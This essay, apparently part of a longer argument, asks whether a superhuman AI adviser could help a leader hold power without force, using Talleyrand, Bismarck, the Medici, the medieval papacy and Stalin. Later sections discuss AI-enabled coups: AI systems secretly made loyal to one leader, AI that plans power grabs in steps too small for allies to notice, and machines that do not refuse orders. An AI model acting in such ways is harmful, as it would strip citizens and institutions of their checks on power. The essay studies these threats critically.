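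A quarrel among the four gave him a better opening. Tsar Alexander of Russia wanted most of Poland, and Prussia wanted all of Saxony to make up for the Polish land it would lose. Austria and Britain opposed them. *The Congress of Vienna, 1814-1815*, a review of recent histories, calls this the congress's most important diplomatic issue. By the end of December the Prussians were hinting at war. With two great powers on each side, Talleyrand was like a small party whose votes would complete a majority. On 3 January 1815, Austria, Britain and France signed a secret defensive alliance, and each promised 150,000 troops. France soon joined the meetings of the four, and Prussia settled for about two fifths of Saxony. Talleyrand told his king that the coalition against France had dissolved forever.

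Talleyrand had made France easy to accept as a partner. He asked for no territory, and he defended the king of Saxony on the principle that nobody may take a lawful ruler's throne, the same principle that had restored Louis XVIII. A British register of letters from January 1815, now in King's Collections' *The Congress of Vienna*, lists secret exchanges with him about Poland, so he did not entirely invent his own importance.

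Still, a less gifted envoy might have got much the same result. The quarrel over Poland and Saxony began before Talleyrand reached Vienna. Lord Castlereagh, the British foreign secretary, had wanted to work with France since the summer, and he proposed the secret treaty. France also had about 30 million people, so its promise of 150,000 troops was worth having. The Spanish envoy, Pedro Labrador, backed Talleyrand's protests about procedure, but Spain gained so little that he refused to sign the final settlement. The comparison suggests that a country's power mattered more than its envoy's arguments, though Labrador was also a much worse diplomat.

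Much of Talleyrand's reputation comes from his own letters to Louis. Freksa's *A Peace Congress of Intrigue* (1919) includes extracts under a heading that calls him "the master craftsman of diplomacy". Some historians also think the dinners, salons and friendships of Vienna shaped the ministers' decisions. A socially gifted adviser might be best at using this kind of influence, but according to the review of recent histories, direct links between the social gatherings and the decisions are hard to document.

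On 1 March 1815, Napoleon landed in France after escaping from Elba, and Louis fled. Napoleon found a copy of the secret treaty in Paris and sent it to the tsar, hoping to split his enemies. It was clever, but it failed because they feared him more than they resented one another. The four powers renewed their alliance on 25 March and defeated him at Waterloo in June.

The peace that followed was much harsher than the first. France lost more land and had to pay 700 million francs and support a foreign army of occupation for up to five years. Talleyrand, by then prime minister, resigned in September, before anyone signed the treaty. The tsar disliked him, and so did the royalists who had just won the French elections. He was no less clever than he had been in January, but nobody needed France to complete a coalition any more.

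### What Bismarck told each neighbor

Bismarck became Prussia's chief minister in 1862. Over the next nine years Prussia fought three wars and united most of Germany, and no coalition formed to stop it. In *When Right Makes Might* (2018), the political scientist Stacie Goddard attributes much of this to how Bismarck justified the first war, in 1864. It was fought over Schleswig and Holstein, two duchies that the Danish king ruled but that German nationalists wanted for Germany.

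Prussia had tried to take the duchies in 1848, but Russia and Britain threatened to intervene and forced it to give up. In November 1863 a new Danish constitution reopened the dispute. This time Prussia gave each of its neighbors a reason that was hard for that neighbor to reject.

| Neighbor | What Prussia told it | What the neighbor did |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | Two conservative powers should act together to uphold the 1852 treaty on the duchies | Sent 23,000 troops to help, hoping to hold Prussia to the treaty |
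| Russia | Prussia was defending the treaty, and Danish nationalists were endangering it | Refused to help Denmark |
| Britain | Prussia would respect the treaty | Stayed out, because ministers had promised only to defend the treaty |
| France | Germans in the duchies had a right to self-determination | Stayed out, because Napoleon III had supported the same right for Italians |

Goddard calls this speech "multivocal", meaning that different audiences can each hear a principle they share in it. Prussia chose its words carefully. When the German Confederation, the league of German states, was about to send troops into Holstein, Prussia insisted that it call this an "execution", which recognized the Danish king's title, rather than an "occupation", which denied it, even though the soldiers would do the same thing either way.

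Few of Bismarck's listeners trusted him. Austria's diplomats knew he wanted to expand Prussia, but they believed his promises to respect the treaty would constrain him. When Austrian ministers discussed the alliance in January 1864, only one of them asked what would happen if Prussia broke its word. Two years later, Prussia used the dispute over the duchies as a pretext for war against Austria.

This is probably the best historical evidence for the power of advice, because an AI could have suggested every one of these justifications. The smaller German states had asked Austria for help first, in the name of German nationality, and Austria had refused. It agreed when Prussia proposed much the same invasion in the name of a treaty. But Prussia was also a very different partner, because it had a strong army and the smaller states did not.

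The comparison with 1848 has a similar weakness. By 1864, the Crimean War had ended the friendship between Russia and Austria, and Prussia had helped Russia against a Polish uprising. Goddard replies that Russia could still have stopped Prussia. That may be true, but Russia had less reason to intervene than in 1848 and might have accepted a much worse excuse.

Goddard attributes the result to Prussia's circumstances rather than to Bismarck's genius. Prussia's leaders had ties to both conservatives and nationalists, so each group could believe the leaders were sincere. Austria and Russia also feared that the old treaty system was collapsing and badly wanted a partner who would defend it. The same speeches might have achieved nothing if another country had made them or if the listeners had felt more secure.

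### The army behind the diplomacy

Before fighting Austria in 1866, Bismarck signed an alliance with Italy, which wanted Venice from the Austrians. He also gave Napoleon III vague hints that France might gain something by staying neutral. Napoleon expected a long war that would exhaust both sides and let him dictate the peace.

Instead, Prussia won the decisive battle, at Königgrätz, within three weeks. Its soldiers had rifles that loaded from the back and fired up to five shots a minute, while the Austrians' fired one or two. Prussia brought its troops to the front on five railway lines, and Austria had one. The Austrian side lost about 44,000 men at Königgrätz, including prisoners, and the Prussians lost about 9,000.

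The Prussian army's speed made Bismarck's diplomacy much easier. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance each month that another power will join a war against Prussia. Prussia then has an 81 percent chance of fighting a two-month war without interference, but only an 8 percent chance if the war lasts two years. Bismarck only had to keep France out for a few weeks, which even fairly weak hints could do.

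Bismarck did help to build that army. Macmillan's *Bismarck and the Realpolitik of German Unification* recounts how he forced through its expansion against the liberals in the Prussian parliament. H-Diplo's *Roundtable XI-14*, a discussion of Goddard's book, points out that scholars who study the power of justifications do not deny the importance of material strength.

Bismarck's restraint after Königgrätz may have required more judgment than anything he had done before. The Prussian king wanted to take land from Austria, and Bismarck persuaded him not to. *Anatomie einer Entscheidung*, a study of the decisions that led to the next war, notes that Austria might well have sought revenge. Austria stayed neutral when Prussia fought France in 1870, partly because it had little to win back from Prussia and partly because Russia might have attacked it.

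In 1870, Bismarck encouraged a relative of the Prussian king to claim the Spanish throne. The relative withdrew after France objected, but the king would not promise that his family would never try again. Bismarck then shortened a telegram about the king's talk with the French ambassador so that it read like an insult, and gave it to the press. France declared war six days later. Because France appeared to be the aggressor, the southern German states honored their treaties with Prussia, and no great power helped France.

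Cutting a few lines from a telegram required no resources, and an adviser could have proposed it. But the historian Robert Gerwarth points out that Napoleon III also wanted to distract the French from troubles at home and to stop Prussia's rise. He might have gone to war over the original telegram, or over something else a year later. The trick's success also depended on winning the war. The Germans captured Napoleon and about 100,000 of his soldiers at Sedan within seven weeks of the war's start. If they had lost there, historians would probably call the edited telegram a serious blunder.

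### How Bismarck's system ended

Germany took Alsace and part of Lorraine from France in 1871, which gave France a lasting reason to join any coalition against Germany. In April 1875, after France had enlarged its army, a Berlin newspaper asked whether war was in sight. Britain and Russia both warned Germany not to attack, and Bismarck, who had probably meant only to frighten the French, had to back down. He had isolated France easily when Prussia looked like the weaker side, but he could not do so once Germany had become the strongest country on the continent.

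From then on Bismarck mainly tried to prevent a coalition against Germany. In a memorandum of 1877 he described the situation he wanted, in which every power except France needed Germany and their quarrels with one another kept them from combining against it. Germany allied with Austria in 1879, and Italy joined them in 1882. In 1887 Bismarck added the secret Reinsurance Treaty with Russia. Each country promised to stay neutral if the other went to war with a third great power, unless Germany attacked France or Russia attacked Austria. Germany was now tied to both Austria and Russia, which were rivals in the Balkans, and somebody had to keep reassuring each about the other.

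In March 1890 the new emperor, 31-year-old Wilhelm II, forced Bismarck to resign. Wilhelm did not need to outwit him, because Bismarck, as The New York Review of Books explains, held office by royal appointment, led no party, and had never organized an administration of his own. Goddard adds that the nationalists and conservatives Bismarck had brought together eventually helped unseat him. Wilhelm's new advisers thought the Reinsurance Treaty was incompatible with the Austrian alliance and let it lapse in June, although Russia wanted to renew it. France and Russia agreed on a military convention in 1892, and their alliance was in force by January 1894.

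Bismarck's system for keeping France and Russia apart was already failing while he ran it, although the timing of their alliance makes it look as if only his skill had prevented it. In 1887 his government stopped the German central bank from accepting Russian bonds as security for loans, and Russia turned to Paris for money. There is no way to tell whether the alliance would have come a few years later or not at all if he had stayed in office. It is clearer that a system only its designer can operate will not last after he leaves office. An AI adviser would not grow old, but its client's successor could ignore it just as Wilhelm ignored Bismarck.

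### The Medici and their separate friends

In the early fifteenth century, Florence was a republic governed by a council called the Signoria. To stop any one group from taking control, the city chose new members every two months by drawing names from bags of approved candidates. *Robust Action and the Rise of the Medici, 1400-1434* (Padgett and Ansell, 1993) studies how the Medici took control anyway, by mapping the marriages, partnerships, loans and other ties among 92 leading families.

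Money does not explain which side won. In 1427, the typical family on the Medici side had about 20,900 florins, and the typical one among their opponents, whom historians call the oligarchs, had about 21,100. The Medici themselves had about 200,000 florins, but the Strozzi, on the other side, had nearly 300,000.

The oligarchs' families had married one another all over the city, while most of the Medici's supporters had few ties to any important family except the Medici. Some of these supporters were old families from other districts, and the Medici married into them. Others were newly risen families in the Medici's own district, and the Medici did business with them but did not marry them. Only 14 percent of Medici marriages were within their district, compared with 59 percent of their business ties. For four of the grandest families outside the Medici party, the figures were 36 percent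 of marriages and 31 percent of business ties.

The old families despised the new ones and rarely met them. A supporter who wanted to rebel against the Medici would have had to plot with people he did not trust, and he could reach most of them only through the Medici. The Medici therefore had little reason to fear that their supporters would make a deal without them.

The structure helped the Medici in 1434. The oligarchs had exiled Cosimo de' Medici, the head of the family, the year before, but then the draw happened to produce a council that favored him. On 26 September the oligarchs' leader, Rinaldo Albizzi, told his supporters to bring armed men and seize the city hall. Only some of them came. They saw who else was there, talked it over, and began to leave, much like the five rivals who would each join a coalition only if enough others did. The Medici's supporters gathered quickly to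 defend the council, although Cosimo was in Venice. The council called him home and exiled his enemies.

Padgett and Ansell attribute the difference to the two networks. The oligarchs had many leaders of equal rank, each with several relatives to consult, while the Medici's supporters had only one family to follow. Their evidence is good but not conclusive. The Medici party included 93 percent of the families whose main link to the elite ran through the Medici. But the 92 families were more politically active than the rest of the elite, and some may have married into a party they had already decided to join.

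### Robust action

Cosimo was hard to read. He rarely spoke in public, and he would answer a man who begged for help with little more than "Yes my son, I shall look into that." Padgett and Ansell call his style "robust action", meaning moves that serve several purposes at once, so that nobody can tell which one matters and the person making them stays free to change course. During the wars of the 1420s, for example, Cosimo's bank lent large sums to the city. The loans looked patriotic, earned above-average interest, and put him and then his supporters in charge of an important financial office. New and old families seldom discussed him with each other, and the new families saw him as their champion while the old ones saw him as one of themselves.

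Meanwhile, his opponents had to show what they wanted. War taxes were ruining them and the Medici's friends kept blocking their laws, so they attacked first and came to look like the selfish side.

Vagueness worked for Cosimo because people had to come to him with requests and guess how to please him. An adviser could quickly teach a politician to be vague, but if the leader of the 10-seat party stopped saying what he wanted, the other parties might make a deal without him.

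Cosimo did not plan the network that gave him this position. After a workers' revolt in 1378, the families who regained control refused to marry those who had sympathized with it, including the Medici, so the Medici found wives and husbands in other districts. When the war taxes came, the newer families looked for a powerful neighbor to protect them, and only the Medici would. Padgett and Ansell find no sign that the Medici were organizing elections before 1427, so Cosimo seems to have discovered a party around him and then learned to use it. *Sibyllinische Bilder* (2022) similarly argues that the Medici felt their way toward a crown over several generations, rather than wanting one from 1434.

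### Sixty years of managed elections

After 1434 the Medici kept the republic's institutions but controlled who could hold office. Trusted officials chose which names went into the bags from which officeholders were drawn, so the draw could still look random while producing friendly councils. Cosimo himself held the highest office for only three two-month terms in his life. According to *Florentine politics and the ruling class, 1382-1407*, most historians have believed that the earlier oligarchy also kept republican forms while a few families held the real power, though some have since questioned this.

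The Medici could also call on soldiers, and everyone knew it, though for most of the sixty years nobody had to use force. When opposition to the managed elections grew in 1458, their supporters summoned the citizens to the main square, surrounded it with armed men, and had the crowd approve new controls. In 1466, when several former allies tried to remove him, Cosimo's son asked Milan for troops.

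In 1494 King Charles VIII of France invaded Italy. Cosimo's great-grandson Piero handed over several Florentine fortresses without permission, and the city threw the family out. Piero was a poor politician, but he had inherited the managed elections and two generations of favors, and these didn't help him once a much larger army was nearby. The Medici returned through force rather than persuasion, when Florence let them back in after Spanish troops sacked the neighboring town of Prato in 1512. The city expelled them again in 1527, and another foreign army restored them three years later.

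### Equally clever people who lost

People remember Talleyrand, Bismarck and Cosimo because they won, which makes skill look more reliable than it is. Suppose 1,000 politicians each face five contests. A hundred of them are exceptionally skilled and have a 60 percent chance of winning each contest, while the other 900 have a 50 percent chance. About eight of the skilled politicians and 28 of the others will win all five. Historians who studied only those 36 would probably attribute every record to skill, even though most of the winners had ordinary ability.

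A fairer test also includes people who lost. The Alberti were the pope's main bankers in Florence before the Medici, but the oligarchs still exiled them in the 1390s. Niccolò da Uzzano correctly warned the oligarchs that it was dangerous to let the Medici back into politics. Padgett and Ansell quote Machiavelli as saying that the oligarchs ignored him because they envied his reputation.

Machiavelli is an even better example, since he was an adviser and remains one of the most admired political thinkers. He served the Florentine republic as an official and diplomat for fourteen years and organized its militia. The militia broke and ran at Prato in 1512, the Medici returned, and he lost his post, all before he wrote *The Prince*.

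Comparing the same person's results at different times is also useful, because skill stays roughly constant. In 1805 Talleyrand, then Napoleon's foreign minister, urged him to offer Austria a generous peace. Napoleon instead took large territories from Austria, which fought him again in 1809 and 1813. In 1866 the Prussian king accepted very similar advice from Bismarck, and Austria stayed neutral in Prussia's next war. The two advisers were probably about equally able, but only Bismarck's ruler took the advice. Bismarck did much worse against opponents he could not defeat with an army. From 1878 he banned socialist organizations in Germany, and by 1890 the socialists' share of the vote had risen from under 8 percent to almost 20 percent.

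Skill could still matter, since a clumsier minister than Bismarck might well have provoked Austria, France and Russia all at once in 1866. But it seems to have helped most when somebody already had an army, a bank or a deciding vote, and it could rarely replace one.

### What a far better adviser could have changed

All of these people were human, so their careers cannot show how much a far more capable adviser would achieve, but they do show that some failures came from a lack of insight. Padgett and Ansell stress that nobody in Florence, including Cosimo, could see the whole network of families, because each family knew only its own part. The oligarchs worked hard to surround the Medici at home and neglected Santo Spirito, a district across the river. The Medici found this gap slowly, and their new marriages did not all go there until the early 1430s. An AI with the city's tax and marriage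 records could have pointed it out years earlier. It would have been just as useful to the oligarchs, who could have closed the gap before the Medici noticed it.

Better advice might also have made Bismarck's position safer. An adviser could have told him to build a party that would defend him, or to win over Wilhelm before he became emperor. Even then, Bismarck might have refused to share power with a party, and Wilhelm might have dismissed him anyway.

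Other failures had little to do with a lack of insight. Talleyrand saw that Napoleon was too close to France on Elba, and in October 1814, five months before the escape, he proposed moving him to the Azores, far out in the Atlantic. But France did not control Elba or the Azores, the other governments had not agreed on a plan, and Napoleon escaped before anyone moved him.

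## Whether political dominance can last without force

Suppose the prime minister has kept her rivals divided for six years, and she now orders the reluctant head of the national audit office to suppress a report that would embarrass her. Premise 5, that her position can last without force, depends on how he and thousands of other officials respond to orders like this one.

Someone might obey a prime minister because the police would arrest him if she told them to, in which case she has coercive power over him. If he obeys because he believes a prime minister has the right to give him orders, even if he despises her, she has legitimacy in his eyes. If he defers to her freely because he admires her judgment, she has prestige. Or she may be able to punish him without threatening violence because she controls a procedure, such as choosing the next head of the audit office.

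Good advice could earn her prestige directly. The rest of her power came with her office, including command of the police, which is useless if the police stop obeying her.

### Deference to the skilled

Prestige comes closest to political dominance without force, because people grant it willingly to someone who seems to know what to do. Henrich and Gil-White (2001), in *The evolution of prestige*, argued that prestige began with learning. People who copied the most successful members of their group did well, and they flattered those members to stay near them. Newcomers could then save time by copying whoever was getting the most deference. Henrich and Gil-White contrast prestige with influence through force or threats.

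A small lead in skill could grow into a large lead in influence if people prefer leaders whom others already follow. Morgan, Watson and colleagues (2026) studied this process with experiments and simulations of evolution in *Human prestige psychology can promote adaptive inequality in social influence*. People considered whom others were following as well as how good a leader was, according to ASU News' *From leadership to influencers* (2026), and natural selection favored that habit in the simulations. A prime minister who keeps winning might therefore attract followers who have never examined her judgment themselves.

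*Social and economic consequences of prestige and dominance* (Redhead, Hurtado Manyoma and colleagues, 2025) found that in rural Colombia, prestige brought people advantages, while a reputation for intimidating others brought net costs. But people may not earn prestige through better judgment. *Prestige and dominance-based hierarchies exist in naturally occurring human groups* found that neither prestige nor dominance was related to what people knew about their group's task. Psychologists developed the theory for small, face-to-face groups, and *When do people prefer dominant over prestigious political leaders?* warns that it is hard to apply to modern politics.

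If people defer to an AI's client to learn from her and then find out that her judgment comes from the AI, they may prefer to consult it directly.

A leader can turn prestige into force. In *The Big Man Mechanism*, Henrich and two colleagues describe a leader whose skill attracts a core of loyal followers. They follow him freely, but because they act together, he can use them to threaten people farther away who never admired him.

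### The case that force is secondary

Hume argued in *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741) that every ruler, like a prime minister, depends on the support of others. The governed are always stronger than the few who govern them, so rulers have "nothing to support them but opinion". A Roman emperor could force unarmed subjects to obey, but he had to win over his own guards. Even fear of a tyrant is mostly a belief that other people will obey him, since he can physically overpower only a few people himself.

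Almost two centuries earlier, a young Frenchman, Étienne de La Boétie, made a more radical version of this argument in *The Discourse of Voluntary Servitude* (also translated as *Anti-Dictator*). He argued that a tyrant has only the eyes and hands his subjects lend him, so they can stop serving him instead of fighting him. As for the tyrant's guards, he remarked that more Roman emperors were killed by their own archers than were saved by them.

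The philosopher Hannah Arendt, in *On Violence* (1970), defined power as people's ability to act together, so a single person has it only while a group supports him. She thought violence could destroy power but never create it. Steven Lukes argued in *Power* (1974) that the most effective power shapes what people want, so that they never think of objecting. For example, the head of an audit office whose wishes had been shaped this way would bury a report gladly. Lukes's idea is hard to test because people whose wishes have been shaped look much like people who are simply content. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion by a chatbot barely moved opinions on a single policy.

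The economist Roger Myerson's 2008 paper *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* uses a model to show how a ruler could govern from day to day without force. In the model, two peasants on an island often reach the same ripe field at once. Suppose the harvest is worth 10. If one claims it and the other gives way, the first gets 10 and the second gets nothing. If both claim it, they fight and lose 10 each. Left to themselves, each claims half the time, and on average neither gains anything.

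If everyone on the island recognizes one woman as the judge of such cases, she can settle the dispute by naming one of the two. The one she names claims the harvest because he expects the other to give way, and the other gives way because he expects the first to claim it. She needs no guards to enforce her decision, and she could charge nearly 10 for it. In Myerson's model, her supporters have to fight for her only when a challenger disputes who the judge is, and that contest can be a battle or an election.

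The best argument for premise 5 is that if every army consists of people who have agreed to follow orders, someone persuasive enough could win over an army without having any weapons of their own. But force reduces the number of people a ruler has to persuade. La Boétie describes a tyrant who satisfies five or six favorites. Six hundred people profit under these favorites and maintain six thousand more. The tyrant can use the six thousand against anyone who objects. Without such a force, the prime minister needs the consent of everyone whose cooperation she relies on, including people her policies hurt.

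She would also have to keep renewing that consent. Hume thought the British crown could sway elections because they came only once in seven years. If the crown had to use that influence to win people over for every vote, he wrote, "no skill, popularity, or revenue, could support it".

### Unarmed prophets

Thomas Hobbes is famous for arguing that government needs force, but in *Behemoth*, his history of the English civil war, he wrote that the power of the mighty rests only on opinion. In *Leviathan* (1651), he argued that force is needed to make people keep their promises, because covenants "are but words" without someone to punish those who break them.

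In *The Prince*, Niccolò Machiavelli argued that people are easy to persuade but hard to keep persuaded, so a leader who brings in a new order must be able to compel them once they stop believing. He concluded that armed prophets had succeeded and unarmed ones had come to ruin.

Machiavelli's modern example was Girolamo Savonarola, a friar in Florence who had predicted that a conqueror would cross the Alps to punish Italy. When the French king invaded in 1494 and the Medici fled, Savonarola seemed to have been right. He held no office and commanded no soldiers, but his sermons helped persuade the city to create a Great Council of more than 3,000 citizens. For about three years he was probably the most influential man in Florence.

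In 1497 the pope excommunicated Savonarola, and the following year he threatened to punish all of Florence. In April 1498, a friar from a rival order offered to walk through fire if one of Savonarola's friars would do the same. A crowd waited for hours while the two sides argued about what the men could wear and carry, until it rained and the officials sent everyone home. The next day a mob attacked Savonarola's convent. The government arrested him, and about six weeks later it hanged him and burned his body.

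Guards might not have saved Savonarola, since Florence was also suffering from hunger and plague and had failed to recover Pisa, its port. Machiavelli's rule that armed prophets succeed and unarmed ones fail is also too neat. His armed prophets include Moses and Romulus, about whom we know very little, and Christianity spread for three centuries without an army. Still, Savonarola's fall shows how quickly a leader can lose power when it depends on belief in his special foresight. An AI's client could lose power the same way after one conspicuous mistake. The Great Council, which did not depend on anyone's foresight, lasted 14 years after his death.

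### Allies want a leader they can remove

Hobbes's problem is especially hard for a leader's own allies. They help her win now in return for rewards later, but by then she may no longer need them. She can't enforce the deal in court, and neither can they if she controls the courts.

In Myerson's example, a ruler collects 90 a year and faces a challenger every five years on average. The ruler and the challenger each have 30 captains, who may be officers who bring soldiers or party workers who deliver votes. Each fight costs a captain 5. If the ruler pays each captain 2.5 a year, staying on the winning side is worth 10 to him. Each side is equally likely to win, so his expected gain from a fight is 5, which just covers his cost.

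The wages come to 75 a year and leave her 15. With future income discounted at 5 percent a year, keeping her promises is worth 100 to her in the quiet period after a victory. Paying nobody is worth 360, because she keeps the whole 90 a year until the next challenger comes and finds her without supporters. The captains can work this out too, so they won't fight for her in the first place.

A leader's promise to her captains is believable only if cheating one of them would make the rest remove her at once, so that she gains nothing by it. A threat to abandon her at the next challenge isn't enough, because that challenge may be years away. Myerson concludes that a strong leader needs a court or council where her supporters can tell each other if she cheats them, and can remove her.

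This is a serious difficulty for premise 5. If the prime minister rules by consent alone, her allies want to be able to remove her, and if they can, her position isn't irreversible. Supporters as isolated from one another as the Medici's can hardly plot together, but in Myerson's model they also can't find out whether their leader is cheating the others. A leader with such supporters could recruit nobody once her rivals had more than about 12 captains. A superhuman adviser might make the problem worse, because allies who knew about the adviser would expect it to find the best moment for her to drop them.

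Rulers have gained strength by giving up the ability to break their promises. After the revolution of 1688, the English Crown accepted limits that made lenders confident of repayment. Niskanen Center's *The paradox of power* describes how the Crown could then borrow far more, at much lower cost, and pay for its wars against France, although its promises to lenders were not the only reason it could do so.

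Most dictators never secure their allies' loyalty for good. The political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means in the decades after 1945, and insiders removed about two thirds of them in coups. These leaders usually commanded armies. A leader without an army has no obvious reason to expect more loyalty, though her allies also have less reason to fear her.

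### Obeying because others obey

Consent and fear both depend on what people expect others to do. Officials face much the same choice as the five rivals who would each join a coalition only if enough others did. An official who disobeys alone loses his job, so they may all obey a leader even if none of them wants him.

The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) how much can depend on one person. Suppose 100 officials would like the prime minister to go. The first will disobey whatever happens, the second once one other person has, the third once two have, and so on, so all 100 end up disobeying. But if the prime minister persuades the second official to wait for two others instead of one, the first disobeys alone and the other 99 keep obeying.

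An adviser that could find the second official would save her government with one conversation. But all 100 officials would still want her to go, and if one of the 99 retired and his successor was willing to follow a single rebel, she could lose everyone again. This may be the most accurate picture of what superhuman advice could do for a ruler without force. A leader who manages expectations better than anyone else could look unbeatable for years and then fall in a week, without becoming any less skillful.

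Constitutions can help people resist together. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast, 1997) treats the protection of citizens' rights as a coordination problem. Citizens could stop a ruler from abusing any of them if they all resisted, but they often disagree about what counts as an abuse, and some may benefit from it. Weingast argues that democracy is stable when it is in the ruler's own interest to respect the limits on her power, as it is when she expects citizens to react together if she crosses them.

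Citizens find it hard to know when to react. In *Self-Enforcing Democracy*, Fearon (2006) considers citizens who see how their own lives are going but not how angry everyone else is. Some of their rebellions will be mistakes, and some bad rulers will survive. Regular elections make it easier to know when to react, because everyone notices at once when a ruler cancels one. The prime minister's adviser would therefore tell her never to do anything so visible. She could, for example, weaken the audit office by leaving posts unfilled instead of closing it. That might work for a long time, but it would not help her if she lost an election and had to choose between leaving office and openly refusing to leave.

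### A pope against a king

The medieval papacy held power far longer than Savonarola did, although popes rarely had much of an army. In January 1076 King Henry IV of Germany and many of his bishops told Pope Gregory VII to step down. The next month Gregory excommunicated Henry, forbade him to rule, and released his subjects from their oaths of loyalty.

Gregory could not have sent an army to Germany, but many German princes already wanted to get rid of Henry. A prince who rebelled alone would have broken an oath and faced the king's soldiers. Gregory's sentence gave all of them the same excuse at the same time. That October they told Henry they would no longer accept him as king unless the pope pardoned him within a year of the sentence. He crossed the Alps in winter and waited three days outside the castle of Canossa, in northern Italy, until Gregory forgave him.

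In 1080 Gregory excommunicated Henry again, in much the same terms, but it achieved little. Most of the German and northern Italian bishops now supported the king. Some of Henry's opponents had also lost faith in Gregory, because he had pardoned Henry at Canossa when they wanted the king removed. Henry appointed a rival pope and captured Rome in 1084. Norman soldiers rescued Gregory but plundered the city, and he left with them and died in exile the following year. Gregory's authority had brought Henry to Canossa in 1077, when armed men wanted to act on it, but it could not keep Gregory in Rome once they no longer did.

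Gregory's successors fared better. In 1122 Henry's son gave up the right to present new bishops with the ring and staff of their office, though he kept some influence over who became a bishop in Germany. Popes went on excommunicating kings for generations. In 1303 agents of the king of France seized Pope Boniface VIII at his palace, and within a few years the popes had moved to Avignon, on the border of France.

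The medieval papacy is good evidence that authority without much force of its own can last for centuries. But people already believed in the pope's office when Gregory VII took it over. Hume wrote that antiquity always creates a belief in the right to rule, and La Boétie observed that people who first submit because they must have descendants who obey willingly. An adviser can't give a new leader a habit of obedience built up over a thousand years. The popes also had some armed support, since Canossa belonged to Matilda of Tuscany, an ally with her own soldiers. Even at their strongest, the popes could sometimes bring down a king, but they could not govern Germany in his place.

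### How Stalin used appointments

Joseph Stalin came much closer to complete control, and he began in an administrative role. In 1922 the Soviet Communist Party made him general secretary, a post his better-known colleagues considered dull. His office assigned officials to jobs across the country. Those officials helped choose the delegates to party congresses, which elected the committee that supervised Stalin.

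Shortly before his death in 1924, Lenin urged the party to replace Stalin. Two other leaders, Zinoviev and Kamenev, helped Stalin keep his post because they were more afraid of Leon Trotsky, who ran the army. With their help Stalin defeated Trotsky. He then joined Nikolai Bukharin against Zinoviev and Kamenev, and by the end of 1929 he had defeated Bukharin as well.

A good adviser could have recommended every one of these moves, and they helped Stalin, who controlled appointments, defeat the rival who controlled the army. This strongly supports the idea that political skill can beat weapons. But Stalin rose inside a dictatorship that had already won a civil war. It had outlawed other parties and banned organized groups within its own, so his defeated rivals, unlike the 10-seat party, could not take their supporters elsewhere. By 1927 the political police were helping him against the opposition.

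Force then made Stalin's position permanent. In 1937 and 1938 his police shot about 680,000 people. According to his successor, Nikita Khrushchev, they arrested and shot 98 of the 139 members and candidate members elected to the party's Central Committee in 1934. Many of the dead had supported Stalin against his rivals. He ruled until he died, though he may not have needed the terror to stay in office, since no rival was close to removing him when it began.

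Myerson treats tyrannies like Stalin's as exceptions. Suspicion kept Stalin's subordinates from acting together, and his early supporters must have misjudged him, because they would not have helped a man they expected to kill them. Svolik's work suggests how allies can make that mistake. They see only part of what a ruler is doing, and if he takes power a little at a time, they may recognize the danger only when they can no longer stop him. An AI could be very good at planning steps small enough for each ally to excuse. But the ruler would still need a way to stay in power once his allies understood what he had done, and Stalin used the police for that.

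### When machines replace the people who obey

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn about AI that carries out orders rather than giving advice. In the past, people who seized power needed soldiers to fight and officials to run the country, and those people could refuse. AI systems that can do this work would remove that check, especially if their makers had made them loyal to one leader, whether openly or secretly.

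Arendt foresaw this exception to her own argument. She thought even a ruler who governed by torture needed the support of a secret police. She thought only robot soldiers could remove that need, by letting one man destroy whomever he pleased.

A ruler whose AI only gives advice still needs people to carry out her orders. She may know which general is wavering and what would reassure him, but he can still refuse, and so can the captain under him. Davidson and his colleagues nevertheless list strategic planning and persuasion among the abilities that would be dangerous if only a small group had them. Excellent advice might also help a leader win control of the defense ministry, which might then buy AI-controlled machines that don't refuse orders.

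### Winning an office that commands force

Social victories therefore seem to be more a way to gain coercive power than a substitute for it. In a constitutional state this can happen quickly. The leader of the 20-seat party gained lawful command of the police and the army the same week she won her 55 votes. But the officers obey her because of rules that also require her to leave office when she loses. To stay anyway, she would need officers loyal to her personally, and the quickest way to get them would be to control promotions, as Stalin did.

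The best argument that dominance can last without force is that a leader may never have to break the rules to stay in power. Sweden's Social Democrats held the premiership from 1932 to 1976, except for about three months in 1936, and Japan's Liberal Democrats governed continuously from 1955 to 1993. Neither party needed force to stay in office. With a superhuman adviser, a leader might win every election for the rest of her life, and the fact that she could in principle lose power would be little comfort to her rivals.

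This is a good objection, and it means dominance without force could last for a whole career. But both parties stayed in office partly by giving many voters what they wanted, and by sharing power among many politicians who took turns at the top. That limited what any one leader could do with the power. Both parties also eventually lost and handed over the government. To avoid that, the prime minister would need people willing to keep her in office by force.
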